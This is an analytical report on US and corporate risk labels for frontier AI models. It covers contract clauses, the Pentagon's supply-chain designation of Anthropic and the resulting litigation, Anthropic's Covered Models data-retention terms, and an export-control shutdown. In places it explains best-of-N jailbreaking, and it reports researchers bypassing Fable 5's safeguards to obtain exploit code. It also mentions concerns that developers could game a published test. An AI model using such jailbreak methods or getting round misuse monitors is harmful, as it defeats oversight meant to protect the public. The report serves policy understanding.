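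The clause is hardest to pass on to the developer that supplies the model through an API. A developer that sells access to everyone on standard terms may argue that it is an ordinary supplier, not a subcontractor, and refuse the clause. The Ohio company has then promised advance notice of changes that only the developer can foresee. If the developer's terms exclude liability for customers' losses, as Anthropic's do, the Ohio company, which may well be the smallest business in the chain of contracts, pays for any breach itself.

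Trade associations are already disputing this link in comments on a separate data-protection clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed in June. ACT (2026), which represents small technology companies, asked GSA to confirm that contractors need not extend the clause to open-source developers who host no service. Such a developer may have no dealings with the contractor beyond publishing a licence. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the draft did not make clear which products the clause covers.

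The clause does not require the contractor to disclose any covered frontier model in the product. The letter that introduced the clause is dated 8 May, almost four weeks before the president created the label. If the department added a disclosure requirement, the companies could pass the question along in the same way: the Virginia company would ask the Ohio company, which would ask the developer.

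### Whether private buyers ask about the label

A bank or hospital chain usually asks about a supplier's AI in a security questionnaire. It then writes the important answers into a master agreement, the contract that governs later orders from the same supplier. No known questionnaire or master agreement includes a question about covered status. This is only weak evidence that nobody asks, since companies rarely publish either document.

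Existing question lists include general questions about AI models. GovRAMP, a non-profit that checks the security of cloud products for state and local governments, suggests that public buyers ask whether a supplier built its model or got it from a third party, "and which one". In the EU, a buyer who knows the model's name could in principle look up its status in the Commission's list. The US government has no public list, so a buyer there needs more than the name to determine whether a model is covered.

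Templates and commentary show what lawyers recommend or expect, not what companies have signed. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) offers sample contract language for companies buying AI, drafted from the customer's side, with fallback positions for negotiation. A TechTarget article for technology executives raises the question of whether the order's review will stay voluntary for suppliers that work with federal agencies.

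De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks business customers should be able to find out what makes a model covered. Her reason is continuity of service. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, customers discovered that a government decision could take away a critical supplier without warning. But asking about the label would not have protected them, because the government acted through export controls, almost two months before the framework was complete. A customer worried about losing its model would learn more by asking the supplier what happens if any authority restricts the model, and how quickly the product can switch to another.

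### Making promises about a secret

A bank that also uses the Ohio company's software might want a representation that the product contains no covered frontier model. The Ohio company would then ask the developer, which may not know, either because it never asked the government or because the NSA tested the model and told nobody. Or the developer may know but be unable to say. In early August, Axios reported that the framework was expected to include confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The order attaches such rules to the government's access to a developer's model. It isn't public whether they also stop the developer from telling customers about a designation.

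An unqualified "no" from the Ohio company would therefore be a guess. If the model turns out to be covered, the representation was false when the company signed it, even though the company hid nothing. The company could instead make the narrower statement that, to its knowledge, no authority has told it or the developer that the model is covered. That would be honest, but it would also be true if the NSA director had labelled the model a month earlier without telling anyone.

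The Ohio company could give a warranty without knowing whether the model is covered, but it would struggle to price one. If a breach would cost it $500,000 and it puts the chance that the model is covered at 20 percent, the warranty has an expected cost of 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000. At 5 percent the expected cost is $25,000, and at 60 percent it is $300,000. Without seeing the threshold, the company has little basis for choosing among these estimates. To collect for a breach, the bank would have to prove that the model was covered, and the evidence is classified.

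The meaning of the term is open to dispute. The Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but the order bases the label on hacking ability. A model that is excellent at medicine and law but poor at finding software flaws might fit the think tank's description and fall below the NSA's threshold, so a contract that uses the phrase without defining it could lead to disagreement. The threshold may also change, because the order directs the agencies to maintain the tests as well as develop them. They could tighten the standard without public notice, and a model that hasn't changed since the parties signed could gain the label.

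A careless answer is more dangerous in a federal contract. A contractor that certifies "no covered models" without asking its suppliers could be accused of reckless disregard, while one that admits it doesn't know might lose points or be ineligible. The second contractor could challenge the contract terms or the scoring of its bid, but Tillipman warns that such a challenge might not reach the classified test behind them.

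Parties can avoid some of this by tying their duties to events they can observe. The Ohio company could promise to pass on any notice of designation it may lawfully share, say within five days. It could also promise to tell the bank if the developer delays a release at the government's request. These promises would not reveal a secret designation, but the company could keep them and the bank could prove a breach.

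### A public screen with a classified test behind it

There are strong reasons to keep the test secret, and the main critics accept them. Tillipman writes that developers would game the test almost immediately if the government published its prompts, attack methods and scoring rules. Publishing this material could help attackers too. The NSA also has classified information about real threats that a civilian office would struggle to match.

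The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public can't learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

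De Mooy's proposal borrows from export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds for sensitive technology, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Exporters could check their products against the published figures to see whether the rules applied. For AI, the government would publish screening criteria based on training compute or on broad categories of capability, and models that met them would undergo the classified tests. A developer could then predict, before finishing a training run, whether the government would want to review the model.

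She doesn't claim such a screen would measure danger. A compute threshold would have the same weaknesses as the EU's, and further training can add dangerous skills with little extra compute. She would therefore combine the screen with capability tests and checks on later changes to a model, and let officials update the criteria.

Other proposals would change who assesses the models. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standard and accredit outside testers, with the NSA supplying its threat information in a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up part of the access period, which is at most 30 days.

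A public screen would solve only part of the contract problem. Suppose the government set it at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a bill before Congress that De Mooy discusses. The Ohio company could truthfully tell the bank that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP was below the screen. If the model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company could say only that the government might review it. The bank would still not know the result of a review unless the developer was free to share it. De Mooy would also require a written decision from a fixed list of outcomes, such as "proceed", "proceed with conditions" or "limited deployment". Those outcomes would be more useful to the bank than the label, because they would show whether the bank could keep using the model and on what terms.

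## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

The supply-chain-risk designation already has its own clauses in many federal contracts, unlike the covered frontier model label. In March 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, the first American company to receive it, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The designation keeps Anthropic's products out of certain defence work, but agencies and at least one contractor also dropped Claude from work it didn't cover. Two federal courts have disagreed on whether the government broke the law.

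### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing some offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

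In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that Congress hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to operate within the law and that no supplier should have a veto.

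Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

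Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

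The formal designation was narrower than the post. It came in two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different statute. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the restriction into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

### Two statutes and their clauses

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier when the Pentagon buys national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion must be aimed at the danger of an adversary sabotaging or subverting such a system, for example by planting a harmful function in it. The Secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

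The Pentagon puts this power into contracts through the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules. One provision, 252.239-7017, notifies bidders that the government may consider secret intelligence about them and their suppliers. A very short clause, 252.239-7018, *Supply Chain Risk* (2022), requires the winning contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what it provides to the government.

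An early version of that clause had to be included in subcontracts too. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015) removed that requirement after a commenter warned that losing a supplier far down the chain could disrupt every company above it. U.S. Code's *Section 3252* still lets the Pentagon refuse consent to a subcontract or direct a contractor to exclude a particular supplier.

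The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), works through a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. FAR's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), clause 52.204-30, bars a contractor from providing a banned supplier's products to the government or using them "as part of the performance of the contract". Contractors must include the clause in every subcontract, and National Law Review notes that it makes no exception for small businesses or off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon's letter to Anthropic limits the FASCSA designation to the Pentagon's own purchases.

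A new FASCSA order binds an existing contract only after a modification adds it. Until then, the contractor must still check SAM.gov, a government website, at least every three months and report any use of a banned product on the contract.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered in Anthropic's case | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Pentagon purchases generally |
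| Main contract clause | DFARS 252.239-7018 | FAR 52.204-30 |
| Subcontractors | No flow-down, but the Pentagon can direct a contractor to exclude a supplier | Flows down to every subcontract |
| Contractor's unrelated commercial work | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status of the designation | California court set it aside, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court upheld it, 25 September 2026 |

Contractors had little precedent. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a law-firm note, counts only one earlier FASCSA order, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis in 2025. Lawyers also disagreed about what the letters required contractors to do. Mayer Brown told contractors to start the inquiries and reports that the FAR clause requires. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* said there was no FAR clause and no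 compliance deadline, unlike the ban on the Chinese company Huawei, which had both.

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes have different review procedures. On 26 March the court in California temporarily blocked both social media orders and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears FASCSA challenges, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict.

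The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought its limits had been crossed. He said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports connected the executive's question to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry that its supplier might withdraw it, whatever the supplier's motives.

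Anthropic answered that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Amodei had told officials that the company didn't object to the operation, and he had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's lawyers later stopped relying on the remote-shutdown argument and said instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, two judges seemed receptive to concerns about unpredictable AI, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

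On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. An email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the determination, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, also counted against the government.

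The ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. As Lawfare points out, the government could have used ordinary powers to tell main contractors not to use Anthropic on specific contracts.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2-1 on 25 September, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. The majority held that the statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even without a bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost.

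Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to deceptive acts. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

Both designation rulings can stand because the two definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile because the California court concluded that the government was retaliating against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

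On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No outlet has reported a decision on the petition since his article appeared on 20 November. The FASCSA designation remains in force for now.

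### How far agencies and customers went

Lawyers told contractors early on that they could keep using Claude outside their government work. Goodwin saw no legal reason to abandon it for internal use and advised companies to "resist the urge to make immediate changes". The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

However, Hegseth didn't withdraw the ban, and the government's lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) warned on 2 March that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally. The California court similarly said that the Pentagon has broad freedom in choosing contractors and so could quietly stop hiring those that ignored the ban.

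Agencies outside the Pentagon moved first. By early March at least a dozen had suspended or ended their use of Claude, including the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The Pentagon's designation required none of this. The agencies were following the president's order, so their actions are poor evidence of voluntary caution. The California court later found that the order was unlawful retaliation.

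The best-documented contractor is an unnamed Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract. It replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which isn't part of the Pentagon. Even in this case the motive is uncertain, because the FDA's parent department was disabling Claude at the time and the partner may just have been following its customer's lead.

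Evidence about other companies is less specific. Nobody in the case disputed that many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude, but the designation may have covered some of that work. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" without naming the companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, though they did not necessarily leave. The court's order gives no example of a company that dropped Claude from purely commercial work.

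Some federal agencies kept using Anthropic's models or came back to them. According to news reports cited by the court, the NSA and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. When the deployments began, the California injunction had already suspended the president's order, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose FASCSA designation was still in force.

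Anthropic forecast that if all the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". These are a plaintiff's predictions, and they include the effects of the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but the judge gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. Neither side's evidence isolates the cost of the designation itself.

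### A label on a supplier

The designation covers Anthropic, its affiliates and every product that meets the statutory definitions, so a defence contractor can't avoid it by switching to an older or weaker Claude model. It doesn't measure how dangerous Claude is, and an equally capable model from a competitor doesn't have it. The Pentagon didn't base the designation on training compute or a test score, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

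The case is also an unreliable guide to how customers would react to a label based on capability. The president had publicly attacked Anthropic, and Hegseth had threatened the military business of anyone who dealt with it. Companies that dropped Claude may have feared angering the Pentagon more than breaching a contract clause. An entry on the EU's list of systemic-risk models would involve no comparable threat, so customers would probably react less strongly.

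The order of events may be more relevant to other labels. GSA suspended access to Anthropic's models on the day of the posts, before either letter existed. Contractors then spent weeks trying to work out which contracts the designation affected. Buyers who can't easily tell what a label covers may avoid everything it might cover, and that could happen with a capability label too.

### One defence contract and ten commercial customers

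A hypothetical company in Texas sells software for scheduling vehicle repairs. Its customers are an Air Force base and ten private delivery firms. The software uses Claude to summarise mechanics' notes, and the company's programmers use Claude to write code. The Air Force contract contains FAR 52.204-30, and the Air Force has modified it to add the Anthropic designation.

The company has to switch the Air Force version to another model. Its staff must also stop using Claude for any work under that contract, such as writing reports or building custom features. The code shared by all eleven customers is a harder problem because programmers wrote some of it with Claude, and the clause leaves unclear whether running that code counts as using Anthropic's product. The trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on this kind of work.

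To find out where it has used Claude, the company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has, but the clause doesn't require an audit. If the inquiry shows that the company used Claude on the contract, it must report the product and the supplier within three business days. It then has ten more business days to explain how it had tried to prevent this and what it will do in future. Before its next bid, FAR requires it to search SAM.gov for orders again and include a representation about banned products in its offer. It has nothing to certify about the ten delivery firms, but its statements about its Air Force work are accurate only if it has kept that work separate from its work for the delivery firms.

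The company might still drop Claude everywhere. Suppose a separate Air Force version costs $50,000 to build, and maintaining two versions and keeping the records costs $55,000 a year. Over three years the company pays $50,000 + 3 × $55,000 = $215,000. Replacing Claude for all eleven customers costs $120,000 upfront, plus $20,000 a year because the new model makes more mistakes, for a three-year total of $180,000. The company therefore saves $35,000 by replacing Claude for everyone, including the ten customers whose software the designation doesn't cover.

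These figures are invented, and modest changes reverse the result. If the new model's mistakes cost $40,000 a year, replacing Claude everywhere costs $240,000 and separation is cheaper. The company could also give up the Air Force contract, which would be cheapest if the contract earns less than $60,000 a year in profit. The delivery firms would then keep Claude, and the Air Force would lose a supplier.

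The litigation makes the choice harder. If the full D.C. Circuit overturned the designation after one year, the company would have spent $105,000 on separation and could stop paying for it. Replacing Claude everywhere would have cost $140,000 by then, and the company would have to pay again to switch back.

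## Anthropic's Covered Model list, the 2026 shutdown and API terms

Anthropic's Covered Models list is a risk label that a private company created and can change on its own. Its effect on customers is easy to document because Anthropic publishes the list, the contract terms attached to it and the error message that customers get. Customers objected to the terms and won concessions within three months. But they had no say when the US government used an export-control order to force the same models offline three days after the first designations.

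### The list and the contract terms behind it

Anthropic has designated Covered Models on three dates in 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Each pair is two versions of one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It is for general use, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Both versions get the label, so adding safeguards doesn't remove it.

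Anthropic says it lists models whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. It mentions "capability thresholds" but gives no figures, so customers can't predict whether the next model will be listed, though they can quickly check a current one.

The label gets its legal force from Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are part of the customer's contract. Section F lets Anthropic keep and review the inputs and outputs of Covered Models, even where it had earlier promised zero data retention. An earlier version of the terms had no such section and included, without qualification, the statement that Anthropic's technology gave it no access to what customers stored on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The current version makes that statement subject to Section F.

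Anthropic says the policies "follow the model", so a customer can't avoid them by buying Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data stays in Amazon's cloud for customers of Amazon Bedrock and in Google's for customers of Google's Agent Platform. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention must set up a separate Azure subscription for the listed models.

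A designation can also take effect faster than an ordinary change to the contract. Most changes to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them. But adding a model to the list doesn't appear to count as a change, because Section F already allows it and sets no notice period. On this reading, Anthropic could designate a model that customers already use without the 30-day wait. It seems to have designated every model at launch so far, so the retention rule has applied to customers only when they chose to switch models.

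### Why Anthropic wants thirty days of data

Anthropic justifies retention by arguing that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot compare the versions, whereas a system that stores requests for a month can detect the pattern. Anthropic also cites espionage and data-extortion campaigns as examples.

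Automated systems review the stored data. Anthropic says its staff can't read this data by default, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after the automated systems flag it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days. But it keeps flagged content that violates its usage policy for up to two years, as Babu reported for Reuters in June. A company would be overpromising if it told its own clients that everything is deleted after 30 days.

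### A company moves to a listed model

A hypothetical company in Denver checks loan contracts for 30 banks. It uses Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't on the Covered Model list, through an API account with zero data retention. It has promised the banks that no AI provider will store their documents. It now wants to use Fable 5.2.

The company's first requests to the new model fail, as the hospital software firm's did, and return a message that the organisation or workspace must have data retention enabled. (A workspace is a division of an API account with its own settings.) Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how to enable it. The company can't change the setting for its default workspace separately from the rest of the account, so an administrator creates a new workspace, selects 30-day retention and accepts a notice that Section F now applies there. Requests to Fable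 5.2 from the new workspace then succeed, usually at once. The change isn't retroactive, and the old workspace keeps zero data retention.

If the company sends 2,000 contracts a day through the new workspace, about 60,000 of them (30 days × 2,000) will be in storage at any time after the first month. The company can turn retention off again, but it then loses access to the model. If it has protected the workspace with its own encryption keys, the setting is locked, and it would have to move its work to another workspace to return to zero retention.

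The paperwork is likely to take longer than the technical change. The company needs each bank's agreement before it sends that bank's contracts to the new workspace. If 24 banks agree and six refuse, it has to send the 24 banks' documents to Fable 5.2 and the other six banks' documents to Opus 4.8, and test both versions of its product whenever it changes something. Anthropic's label then determines which model processes the six banks' documents, even though those banks have no contract with Anthropic.

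### Health data and resellers

Anthropic says a single API account can't be HIPAA-ready and have zero data retention at the same time. A firm like the one that sells note-writing software to hospitals would need two accounts if it wanted a HIPAA-ready one for its product and zero retention for its programmers, who use the coding tool Claude Code. The programmers still couldn't use a listed model on patient data through either account. To do that, they would need a particular type of enterprise plan with a special configuration.

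Anthropic's health-data agreement also doesn't cover Claude when a customer buys it through another company's cloud. That customer has to ask the cloud provider what the provider's agreement covers.

Resellers have to pass the retention rule on to their customers. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 9 June, it left the model off by default for business customers. An administrator had to enable it, and doing so counted as acknowledging that Anthropic would keep the prompts and outputs. The other Claude models in Copilot, which were not on the Covered Model list, stayed under zero data retention.

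### Customers push back

Some customers declined the new terms. The best-known example is Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Babu reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention rule, because it was concerned about customer data and confidential information. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was offering the model to its business customers at the same time.

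The report about Microsoft is plausible but is based on unnamed sources who spoke to The Verge. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters, and later articles repeat the claim without confirming it. It is also unclear how long the restriction lasted.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this case and reports that many businesses also declined the model, but gives no number.

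Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and said on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep zero data retention for eligible API customers. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a signal about the type of suspected misuse but doesn't receive the prompts. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only across many interactions, but disagreed that the provider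 must hold the data to find them.

### Anthropic's retreat

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the data, but they send warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

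The customers had explained that adding another company to those that store their data is a lot of work, because they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts, much as the Denver company would. Some also work under rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any human review.

EFS gives them that control, along with some expense and extra work. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The customer's security team also has to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

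Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. This exception is for customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic can modify or withdraw it. A bank that uses Fable 5.2 to check its own loan contracts might qualify. The Denver company sells its software to others, so it would need separate terms that let it offer the exception to its clients. Anthropic has agreed to such terms only for "certain products".

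Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, called the change a reversal and attributed it to pressure from customers. That pressure was real, but the headline overstates the change. Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default and applied it again to Fable 5.2 in November. Under EFS, the data is still kept for a period, but in a different place. Large regulated companies got an exception, while small customers without one still face roughly the June terms.

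It is also unclear how private either company's system is. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that software has to read data to scan it, wherever the data is, so "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or explained whether a court could order a customer to hand over the stored logs in a lawsuit against the AI provider. A court had already ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never held their data.

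### The nineteen-day shutdown

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

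The legal instrument was an export control, not a risk label. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains that an export rule could stop sales inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology on US soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and such exports need a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't limit access to Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

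The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the results. If the results are right, the order removed two models from the market but left others that could do the same things.

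Some commentators saw the order as another attack on Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in court. Others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

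If Girnus is right, developers have a reason to avoid public labels such as Covered Model, because a government could cite them as an admission. But there is no evidence that officials relied on Anthropic's list. Anthropic cited its retention rule in its defence, as one of the measures that let it detect and study jailbreaks.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after a 19-day outage. Anthropic promised only to restore Fable 5 on other companies' clouds "as quickly as possible", and was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners.

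When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. A company that had tested its product on Fable 5 in June therefore had a reason to test it again in July.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. It said some of these commitments were existing work and others were new proposals. Nobody has published evidence that they were formal conditions for lifting the controls. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the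 Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory preclearance.

### Who bore the loss

Anthropic's commercial terms put most of the loss from a suspension on customers. The suspension clause excludes Anthropic's liability when it stops a service for legal reasons. Anthropic only has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume the service as soon as it reasonably can.

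Other terms would block most claims even without that clause. Anthropic offers the service "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted service. Its general limit on liability excludes lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and caps everything else at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The indemnity covers only intellectual-property claims. If a change in the law leads Anthropic to amend its terms, the amendment takes effect immediately instead of after 30 days, and the terms provide no compensation for it.

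A customer's loss depended on how easily it could switch models. If the Denver company had moved to Fable 5 on launch day, it could have gone back to Opus 4.8 within the hour, because it had used that model until three days before. A competitor might have launched a product that worked well only on Fable 5. If it had 30 clients each paying $2,000 a month and had promised them a 25 percent refund for any outage longer than a day, it would have owed 30 × $2,000 × 0.25 = $15,000. It couldn't have recovered that money from Anthropic under the standard terms.

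Anthropic lost revenue too, since API customers pay for what they use and couldn't send requests to the unavailable models. It reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, but only if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, attributes this claim to a single report in Forbes. There is no report of compensation for API customers.

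No published account estimates customers' losses. They were probably modest, because the models had been on sale for only three days and few companies can have depended on them. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* expected little immediate effect on law firms because most legal software ran on other models. Greenberg Traurig singled out software that automatically adopts the latest model, which could have moved to Fable 5 without the customer deciding to switch. A similar order against a model on sale for a year would do far more damage.

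Contracts between software companies and their own clients may not settle who pays either. A typical contract has an uptime guarantee and a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, argues that a government order against a supplier fits neither. The supplier can say that a suspension required by law isn't an outage, and the customer can reply that the force majeure clause lists earthquakes and wars but not regulatory orders. The law firm Bristows recommends rethinking force majeure, export-control and suspension clauses in any deal involving frontier models.

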